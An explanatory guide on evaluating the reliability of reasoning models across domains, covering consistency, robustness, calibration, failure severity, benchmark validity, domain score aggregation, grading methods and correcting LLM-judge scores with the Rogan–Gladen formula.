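# How to evaluate the reliability of reasoning models across domains

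## What reliability and reasoning mean in an evaluation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers and outside researchers test these models on questions from many fields, including law, medicine, mathematics and programming. Reasoning and reliability are separate properties, and an average score is weak evidence of either, although evaluators often conclude from the scores that a model reasons well and that people can rely on it.

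### Models, items and runs

A language model is a program that continues text. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines it formally as a model that assigns a probability to each possible output, given the input. The input, or prompt, contains the question and any accompanying instructions or documents. The model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

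A user can prompt any language model for intermediate steps, but developers train a reasoning model to produce them without being asked, a distinction made in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded attempts. The reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) calls the text before the answer an internal chain of thought. This text typically contains hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks, according to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), and DeepSeek-R1 separates it from the answer with special markers. All major general-purpose models now receive this kind of training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report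 can track*. Testers can usually adjust how much a model reasons.

An evaluation gives a model a set of items. An item is one question or task together with the rule for marking it, and a run is one attempt at one item under fixed conditions. These terms vary between sources. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an intergovernmental group, calls a single attempt a "trial" and uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations. Some items are multiple-choice; others ask for free text, which a person or a second model grades against written criteria. The test setup consists of the prompt, tools, time or token budget, number of attempts and surrounding software.

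A domain is the field or kind of work that the test items come from, such as law or radiology. Many published evaluations are broad showcases, which cover many domains with a few items in each, mainly to display what a model can do. Ability varies a good deal between domains, so a good score in mathematics is poor evidence of ability in radiology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes ability as "jagged", with leading systems strong on some difficult tasks and weak on some simpler ones.

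Accuracy is the share of outputs that the marking rule counts as correct. A model that answers 83 of 100 contract-law questions correctly has an accuracy of 83% on those questions. *New Report*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this benchmark accuracy, where a benchmark is a fixed set of items that testers reuse. The report distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. A lawyer who wants to use the model on new questions needs the generalized figure, which testers can only estimate. Testers must also consider construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability they claim to measure. For example, a set of contract-law questions might mostly test vocabulary.

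### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Suppose an insurance office tries two models, and each fails on three claims in ten. The first fails on every handwritten form and succeeds on everything else. Once the staff notice this, they process the handwritten forms themselves and leave the rest to the model. The second fails with no pattern, and may get a claim wrong in the afternoon that it handled correctly in the morning. It is as accurate as the first, but the staff have to check every claim, which removes most of the benefit of using it.

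Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an organisation can work around failures on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks each time. If nobody can tell beforehand which tasks the model will fail, it helps little that they are always the same ones. Random failure even has one advantage, since a second attempt may succeed, while repeating a task that the model always fails does not help. That advantage is only available where somebody can compare the attempts before any of them takes effect.

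Real scores can hide the same difference. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set had word problems about small tables of data, and the other had logical arguments that the models had to judge valid or invalid. The models were more likely to get the same argument right on one run and wrong on another, while their results on the table problems varied more from question to question.

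In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature. A perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they doubt that gains in accuracy will soon be enough to ensure reliability. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they would want accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of the remaining failures stopped mattering, and they do not think current designs are on track to reach that.

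### The four dimensions of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job for a stated length of time, under stated conditions, without failing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why this definition does not carry over directly to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and there is no agreement on whether that counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will meet, and the software and data around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore looked for concerns that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial plants. They found four, which they propose as a working basis for measurement.

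Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same item is run again. Aviation standards require deterministic behaviour from flight-critical software, and a reactor's protection system must respond identically every time a shutdown is needed. An airline's customer-service agent is inconsistent if it receives the same refund request five times under the same policy and approves it only three times. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. An inconsistent model can score very well on pass@k and poorly on pass^k.

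Robustness means maintaining performance when the input or setting changes in ways that should not change the answer. US aviation rules require tests of sensors under extreme temperatures and vibration, and carmakers test how a vehicle performs with a failed sensor or in bad weather. Similarly, a travel-booking agent should book the same flight whether a customer asks for "Friday morning" or "Friday AM".

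Predictability is how well people can foresee a system's failures. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. With a language model, the usual warning is its stated confidence, which can fail in calibration or in discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A code-checking model is badly calibrated if it gives its bug reports 90% confidence but only 55% of them are right. Discrimination is giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If the same model gave every report 70% confidence and 70% of them were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a programmer decide which reports to trust.

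The last dimension is bounded severity of failure, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety in a deliberately narrow sense. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but tolerates minor faults far more often. Two file-management agents might each complete 80% of their tasks, but when they fail, one puts a document in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes it. Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. For a model that only answers questions, severity depends on what the reader does with the answer. Acting on a tenfold error in a drug dose could kill someone, while a misspelled drug name is a nuisance.

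These dimensions are a choice, as the researchers say, and a higher score is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. The list also leaves out deliberate attacks and server downtime. Its main merit is that it measures something other than capability. In the group's own tests, accuracy rose much more than reliability.

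### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Reasoning is harder to define. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions that separate reasoning from two other ways of reaching a right answer.

Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of text from the model's training data, and it typically fails if the wording changes more than slightly. For example, a question might ask for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who had never seen the term could not work it out from the question.

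Comprehension, in this rather narrow usage, means answering by learned association, which still works when the wording changes. In one test item, Sammy wanted to go to where the people were, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. A model can pick the right option, "populated areas", just from the link between "people" and "populated".

Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect a question to its answer. The number of steps is not fixed in advance, because each result affects what to try next and when to stop. In one multiple-choice question, a report says that a special education programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and someone concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The solver has to find the flaw in this argument, and the correct option is that the investigators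 had unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education. To find it, the solver has to work out what the conclusion depends on and check each option against that.

These definitions work better for classifying solutions than for classifying questions. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, while a model that has seen ten thousand can solve the next one from familiarity. If the question itself was in the training data, the model can recite the answer. So when a benchmark's makers say it tests reasoning, they are describing what they hoped solvers would have to do.

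Researchers also disagree about whether to define reasoning by a model's answers alone or also by the process that produces them. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) finds the published definitions unclear, and notes that some people may be content with a system that seems to reason if it gets more answers right. Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should check whether the intermediate steps are sound and whether the answer depends on them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is more sceptical, and describes language models as generators of likely tokens whose output only resembles human reasoning.

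The written chain of thought does not settle the dispute by itself. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* treats it as showing whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or merely arrived at one. But the chain may be a plausible story that had little to do with the answer, a problem that Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge and want researchers to measure. The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Marked answers can support the claim that a model gets legal questions right, but the claim that it reasons about law also needs evidence about the steps, unless the evaluator defines reasoning as getting the right answers.

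### Two kinds of distractor

Testers sometimes cite resistance to distractors as a sign of reasoning, but they use "distractor" to mean two things. An answer distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, like the desert in the item about Sammy. A context distractor is irrelevant or misleading material in the prompt. For example, a careless solver might add the brother's age to the total in "Mia has 12 apples and buys 9 more. Her brother is 14. How many apples does she have?"

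A model could be good at rejecting wrong options and still be misled by irrelevant facts, so a result about one kind of distractor should not be assumed to hold for the other. Adding a context distractor does not change the correct answer, so such a test directly measures robustness, and any conclusion about reasoning requires a further argument.

### The order of the work

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to start with the objective, then select the evaluations, design the procedure, run it and look for faults. A reliability evaluation needs some extra steps in between and should end with a decision about use.

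Suppose a law firm wants a model to flag missing clauses in supplier contracts. The firm first states the claim it wants to test, for instance that the model overlooks so few missing clauses that a lawyer need only read the contracts it flags. The claim determines the tasks, which should be contracts like the ones the firm actually receives, including long and badly scanned ones. Two lawyers then agree on which clauses are missing from each contract before anyone sees the model's output. The firm runs every contract several times to find out whether the results repeat, and also tests the model with reworded instructions, different file formats and irrelevant correspondence added. It asks the model to rate its confidence in each finding and compares those ratings with the lawyers' answers. After these tests, the firm decides which contracts the model may handle alone, which ones a lawyer must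 still read, and what happens when a missing clause goes undetected.

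## Choosing the claim, the domains and the tasks

Before running any model, an evaluator has to write down the claim, define the population of tasks it covers, sample tasks from that population, and decide how to combine results from different domains. Careful marking and repeated runs cannot make up for testing the wrong tasks.

### Writing the claim

Nobody can test the claim that a model is good at law, because no particular result would contradict it. A law firm could test the claim that a model flags at least 99% of the firm's incoming supplier contracts that lack a required clause, because this claim specifies the task, the documents, the measure and the threshold.

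It also determines which errors matter most. A lawyer loses a few minutes reading a sound contract that the model flags, but nobody reads a faulty contract that it passes. The firm therefore needs high recall (the share of faulty contracts that the model flags) and can accept lower precision (the share of flagged contracts that are faulty). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool, where the choice depends on whether the employer worries more about missing strong candidates or letting weak ones through.

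NIST covers this step in AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations. It announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December the news list of NIST's AI centre still showed no final version. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document the intended use of the results, the ability they want to measure, and whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy. For the law firm, bar exam questions would be a proxy, and its own old contracts would be close to a direct measure. NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suited to subjective or changing work or to tasks that involve a person throughout.

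The International Network, which built its own guide on this draft, warns that evaluators who decide to automate the marking tend to favour whatever a machine can mark easily. NIST has since drafted a companion document, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

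An evaluation can miss the most important harm if it tests a poorly chosen claim. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, applied the AI 800-2 draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers. It was looking for racial steering, which means directing buyers to different neighbourhoods because of their race. NFHA and its co-signatories report in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions were about what to measure and why. A model that steers buyers could get full marks on a test of whether the recommended houses fit the buyer's budget. To detect steering, the evaluator has to submit requests that differ only in the buyer's race and compare the recommendations.

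Princeton University's researchers object to a different omission: the draft doesn't list reliability as an objective of its own. It concentrates on capability, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The researchers want NIST to add reliability partly because its general framework for AI risk already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and partly because the objective determines which benchmarks are suitable. To measure reliability, a benchmark must allow testers to run the same item repeatedly, vary the wording and setting systematically, and collect the model's confidence. It must also state which actions are forbidden so that testers can count and grade violations. A benchmark chosen before the evaluator considers reliability may meet none of these requirements.

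The draft treats the number of repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is reasonable for a developer comparing two training methods by their average scores, but it is not enough for a claim about unsupervised use. The Princeton researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be adequate for a model that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from 14 models and more than 500 runs on a limited set of benchmarks, but the argument about choosing benchmarks does not depend on it.

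### From a population to a sample

The population is every task the claim covers. For the law firm, that means future contracts, and last year's contracts have to stand in for them. A claim about "graduate-level science" has no such archive, so the evaluator has to decide which sciences count and whether the claim covers laboratory work or only written questions.

Suppose the firm received 2,000 contracts last year, of which 1,500 followed a standard form, 400 contained the supplier's own amendments and 100 were bad scans. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about five bad scans, too few to say much about them. The firm can instead sample each group separately (stratified sampling), taking 40 standard contracts, 30 amended ones and 30 bad scans. Say the model handles 39, 27 and 18 of these correctly.

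That is 84 out of 100, but 84% is a poor estimate of how the model would do on all the firm's contracts, because scans make up 30% of the sample and only 5% of those contracts. The firm has to weight each group by its real share, which gives 0.75 × 97.5% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.1%. It now has a fair overall estimate and knows not to use the model on scans.

Many benchmark makers start from items that happen to be available. This practice, called convenience sampling, can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

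### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of published benchmarks. They describe a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric used together to represent a phenomenon, such as reasoning, that nobody can measure directly.

The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 specialists then excluded more by hand and coded the remaining 445 using a questionnaire about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims in each paper.

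Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, covered by 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% took at least some items from earlier benchmarks. Convenience sampling was the only sampling method in 12.3% and was combined with other methods in another 27.0%, whereas just 17.1% used any random sampling. About half the articles (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

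These figures are approximate. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist journals. Still, the gap between the share of articles that defined their subject and the share that sampled at random is too large for coding errors to explain.

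Although the definition of "reasoning" is contested, a benchmark can still be useful if its makers choose one meaning and state it, or at least say what they exclude, such as repeating memorised answers. This is the first of eight items on Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark makers, which they demonstrate on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Checklist item | How GSM8K's makers did |
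|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | They named informal reasoning on basic arithmetic problems, but did not separate reading comprehension from logic. |
| Measure only that phenomenon | They gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less, but did not build this into the benchmark. |
| Use representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results. Reworded versions of the questions would have helped. |
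| Acknowledge reused data | They wrote all the problems from scratch. |
| Prepare for contamination | They kept no problems back. Models later did markedly worse on new, similar ones. |
| Compare models statistically | They reported several runs with standard deviations. |
| Analyse the errors | They did not, though other researchers later did. |
| Justify the validity | They compared the set with earlier ones, but did not discuss how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. |

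Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they question using its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. An evaluator who has decided what claim to test can use the same checklist to choose among existing benchmarks. The law firm, for example, would want to know whether a legal benchmark's documents resemble its own before looking at any scores.

### One ability or several

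An evaluator who tests ten domains wants to know whether the scores provide separate evidence or repeat the same evidence. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires and use correlations to address it. Two mathematics benchmarks should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity). They should also agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark agreed equally well with every other, there would be no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

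Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, turns this into a statistical model. The starting point is an equation from psychology:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a language model's list of benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and e is measurement error. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability. Researchers know only the scores and estimate the rest by finding the loadings and abilities that best account for the correlations between benchmark scores.

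Language models complicate this because bigger ones tend to do better at almost everything, so the effect of size can look like a general ability. Kearns therefore lets size affect each ability directly, replacing f with w log n plus an error term. Here n is the model's parameter count (how many adjustable values it contains), and w measures how much each ability grows with size.

Kearns also rescales the scores before they enter the equation. If B is a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the new score is based on log[(B − c)/(1 − B)]. This stretches differences near the bottom and top of the range. With four answer options, a rise from 85% to 95% counts for more than twice as much as a rise from 60% to 70%.

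The data covered 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The models generally ranked fairly similarly from one puzzle set to another, with an average correlation of 0.64 between sets, or 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, and the highest was between two sets that both involve recalling the attributes of items in a list.

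With the ordinary equation, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation shared by the puzzle sets. With both changes, three sizeable factors appeared, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the second as tasks that need some understanding of meaning, such as detecting sarcasm, and the smallest as keeping track of several steps.

Comparisons in Kearns's thesis cast doubt on its conclusion that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. A version with the new scale but without the size term produced nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale seems to have split the dominant factor. The full model predicted scores on unseen puzzle sets better than an existing method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

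So the number of abilities partly depends on how the analyst scales the scores. The correlations are more robust, and because of them, ten good domain scores are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. But the correlations are far from perfect, so a model tested in one area still needs testing in others. Kearns's 19 sets consist of multiple-choice puzzles rather than professional work, so they cannot show how closely performance in law follows performance in radiology.

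### Exam questions, work products and a composite index

Three well-known evaluations cover many domains, but they draw on very different populations.

Specialists in many academic subjects wrote the difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which have short, checkable answers. Phan and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) tested candidate questions on leading models and kept those that the models failed. The best score on the full set was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

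The starting score was low partly because the test's makers had removed the questions that models of the time could answer. Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools, which the models in the original test lacked, so the increase reflects both better models and a more generous setup. The result supports the claim that a current model can answer most of a fixed set of very hard questions. It does not measure the model's accuracy on the questions a chemist or historian meets in an ordinary week, because the test does not sample from those questions. Mathematics also has a large effect on the overall score, since it makes up about two-fifths of the test.

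OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, concentrating on work done mainly at a computer. Experienced professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Both models are now several generations old.

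This kind of comparison comes much closer than an exam score to measuring performance at work. It can support a claim that, given clear instructions and the necessary files, a model often produces a document that experts like at least as much as a colleague's. But the model gets a single attempt at a ready-made task, while much of a real job is finding out what the client wants and revising the result. A win rate also leaves out how bad the losing documents were. A legal brief that loses because it cites the wrong statute counts the same as one that loses because of clumsy headings.

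The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the results of several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, introduced version 5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. Because one tester runs all the models, the index is useful for drawing up a shortlist. A 21-point gap is good evidence that one model is stronger across the kinds of task it includes.

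The score of 65 is meaningful only for that comparison. It is not a success rate on any population of tasks, and it depends on which benchmarks the company includes and how it weights them, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Composite indexes also overlap with the evaluations they summarise. Version 4 of this one included Humanity's Last Exam and tasks from GDPval, so a model's score on the index was not independent of its scores on those two evaluations.

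### Combining domain results

Reporting one score for several domains requires a formula for combining the results, and the choice of formula can change which model ranks first. Here are two imaginary models, with their accuracy in per cent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 52 | 78 |
| Radiology | 54 | 48 |
| Mathematics | 96 | 82 |
| Programming | 98 | 84 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **75.0** | 73.0 |
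| **Harmonic mean** | 68.5 | **69.3** |
| **Worst domain** | **52** | 48 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. Model A ranks higher because of its high scores in mathematics and programming. The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which for Model A is 4 ÷ (1/52 + 1/54 + 1/96 + 1/98) = 68.5. Low scores have large reciprocals, which lower the mean. Model B ranks higher here because it has only one low score, while Model A has two. The worst-domain rule uses only each model's lowest score, and Model A again ranks higher.

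A plain arithmetic mean is appropriate when the user will send about the same number of tasks from each domain and mistakes are about equally harmful in every domain. If the workload is uneven, the weights should match each domain's share of the tasks. For an office whose tasks are 40% law, 40% radiology, 10% mathematics and 10% programming, Model A would average 61.8 and Model B 67.0, which reverses their ranking under equal weights. Evaluators who weight domains equally are also making a claim about how people will use the model, but they seldom defend it.

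The harmonic mean gives the model's overall success rate when the office needs the same number of successful results in each domain and keeps giving the model new tasks until it has them. If the office needs 100 from each of the four domains, Model A would need about 584 attempts to produce the 400 successes, a success rate of 68.5%. Outside that situation, evaluators mostly use the harmonic mean to penalise weak domains, and the size of the penalty is then a matter of taste. A zero in any domain makes the harmonic mean zero (strictly, its limiting value is zero), however high the other scores are.

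The score in the worst domain is the right figure when failure in any domain is unacceptable and nobody can send the difficult tasks elsewhere. For example, if a model answers every call to a medical advice line, excellent advice on rashes doesn't make up for poor advice on chest pain. However, the lowest of many scores is often lowest by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 domains and it is tested on ten items per domain, there is a 92% chance that it will score 60% or less in at least one. A broad test with only a few items per domain is therefore a poor way to find a model's weakest domain.

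All three formulas require domain scores on the same scale. An accuracy of 70% on exam questions and a win rate of 70% against professionals are different quantities, and averaging them gives a number with no clear unit. Evaluators should choose the formula before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours the model they prefer.

The report should include the domain scores next to any summary, because readers with a different workload need them to calculate their own average. In the example, the domain scores also suggest using Model B for law and Model A for mathematics and programming, and leaving radiology to people, which none of the summaries shows. An average can also hide differences within a domain. A housing model with a good overall score may serve one group of buyers badly, so NFHA asks for separate results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected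 characteristics. A claim about reliability also needs separate figures in each domain for consistency, robustness, confidence and the severity of failures, because a model that is steady in programming may be erratic in law.

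## Grading the answers and controlling the test conditions

Two graders can score the same answers differently, and a model can answer differently when the tester changes its tools or memory. Evaluators therefore have to measure grading errors and record the test conditions.

### Marking methods, from most to least checkable

Grading is easiest to check when a computer can test the answer directly. A tester can run a model's code on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with known results. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written in its language. This leaves almost no doubt that the proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

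Software tests are weaker because they cover only the behaviour their author thought of. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Many of these solutions were hard to read or ignored the project's standards.

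The tests can also be faulty. *Veritas* (2026) reports results for the reference solutions to 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. In the researchers' environment, 22 of these solutions failed the benchmark's own tests, and 10 more produced no verdict. The same study found 24 airline customer-service tasks in τ²-bench whose correct solution changes nothing in the database. The checker cannot distinguish an agent that rightly refuses a refund from one that does nothing, because both leave the database unchanged.

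Evaluators can test a checker before they rely on it. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document-editing tasks, compared 128 of its checker's decisions with manual marking. The two agreed on 122. Of the other six outputs, the checker wrongly passed three and wrongly failed three. *DocOps* also planted five kinds of error in the outputs of 36 tasks, and the checker caught 174 of the 180 errors.

Exact-match grading compares the final answer with a stored key. It suits numbers and multiple-choice letters, although it gives full credit for a letter reached by a shortcut. It can also reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "1/2" when the key has "0.5". Numerical answers also need a sensible tolerance. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict ranges led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce scientific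 results.

Summaries and translations have many acceptable wordings, so some evaluators measure how much of a reference text reappears in the answer. The best-known measure is ROUGE. In its basic form, for sequences of n words,

ROUGE-n = (number of n-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the answer) ÷ (number of n-word sequences in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should not take aspirin before surgery" and the model writes "The patient should take aspirin before surgery". The model's answer is dangerously wrong, but it contains seven of the reference's eight words and five of its seven word pairs, so it scores 87.5% on ROUGE-1 and 71% on ROUGE-2. "Stop aspirin until the operation is over" is correct, but it shares only "aspirin" and "the" with the reference, so it scores 25% and 0%. ROUGE is therefore unsuitable for judging whether an answer is correct.

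A language model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer even when it is worded unexpectedly. The evaluator gives the model the question, the answer and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria. This method is cheap enough for marking thousands of answers, but the evaluator can check the grades only by having some of the answers marked again.

Experts are needed to grade answers when even the criteria require professional judgement, as with a legal brief. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree. At least two should grade the same sample of answers independently, without knowing which model wrote which answer, so the evaluator can report how often they agree.

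The kind of output largely determines the method.

| Output | Usual marking | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Running tests | The tests miss a fault or are faulty themselves |
| Formal proof | Proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
| Number or multiple-choice letter | Exact match | A right answer fails on format, or a lucky guess passes |
| Summary or translation | Overlap or a model judge | A wrong answer with the right words passes |
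| Legal memo or care plan | Model judge or experts | Markers disagree, or reward style |

An evaluation that covers programming, mathematics and law will probably use a different grading method for each, and each method has its own errors. So a model that scores 80% in both programming and law may not be equally good at them.

### How well model judges agree with people

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic marking with human marking on several kinds of task. It tested image and video generators, which had to draw their solutions, so the figures do not apply directly to text. Ordinary programs marked the mazes by tracing the drawn path and the Sudoku grids by reading the digits. A model that can interpret images judged the other tasks in this table.

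| Task | Marker | Generator | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Program | Three video models | 100% |
| Mazes | Program | Three video models | 95.56–100% |
| ARC visual puzzles | Model judge | Veo-3 | 94.90% |
| Physical events | Model judge | Veo-3 | 65.31% |
| Navigation in a 3D building | Model judge | Veo-3 | 75.33% |
| Navigation in a 3D building | Model judge | Nano-banana Pro | 21.67% |

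The near-perfect figures for mazes and Sudoku are therefore evidence for rule-based checks, not for model judges. The high figure for ARC is also less impressive than it looks, because Veo-3 solved only 4.80% of these puzzles. A judge that marked every output wrong would have agreed with people most of the time, as Cai and colleagues partly acknowledge.

On the 3D navigation task, the judge's accuracy varied with the model it was marking. It passed 85% of Nano-banana Pro's outputs and 22.5% of Veo-3's, but people agreed with it on only 21.67% of the Nano-banana Pro outputs checked. If that agreement figure refers to these pass marks and the checked sample was typical, people would have passed at most about 37% of Nano-banana Pro's outputs. That upper limit counts every output on which they agreed with the judge, plus the 15% that the judge failed.

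LLM judges of text answers also vary in accuracy, from near chance to around 80% on a benchmark cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons, in which case it may fail on different material.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split experts' written reasons for preferring one of two answers into separate points. Each model then chose an answer and listed its own reasons, and a second model counted how many of the experts' points appeared in that list.

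One item asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The first answer left out the product's name and exceeded the limit, and the experts preferred the second. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. The larger model, o3, cited the missing name and the excess length. The smaller o3-mini cited the second answer's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters, so it might have accepted an overlong answer that made the same claim. Even the best models identified only about 40% of the experts' points. This suggests that agreement on verdicts overstates how well these judges check answers, although the figure is not an error rate, since a model may have good reasons that the experts did not list.

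### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An evaluator can correct a judge's score after measuring the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). To estimate these rates, people mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968).

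The judge's observed score combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong answers it accepts:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true accuracy and gets the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

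If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, an observed score of 80% implies a true accuracy of (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65 ÷ 0.80 = 81.25%. At that accuracy, 1,300 of 1,600 answers are right. The judge accepts 95% of the right ones (1,235) and 15% of the 300 wrong ones (45), for a total of 1,280, which matches the observed 80%.

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when the model's true accuracy is 75%. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern for judges in general. This judge would give a score of 47% to a model whose true accuracy is 40%, and 91% to a model whose true accuracy is 95%, which shrinks the real gap of 55 points to 44.

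By the same arithmetic, scores from different domains may not be comparable. Suppose a model is right half the time in both programming and law. Nearly perfect software tests give it a score of about 50%. A lenient grader of legal answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, gives it 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%.

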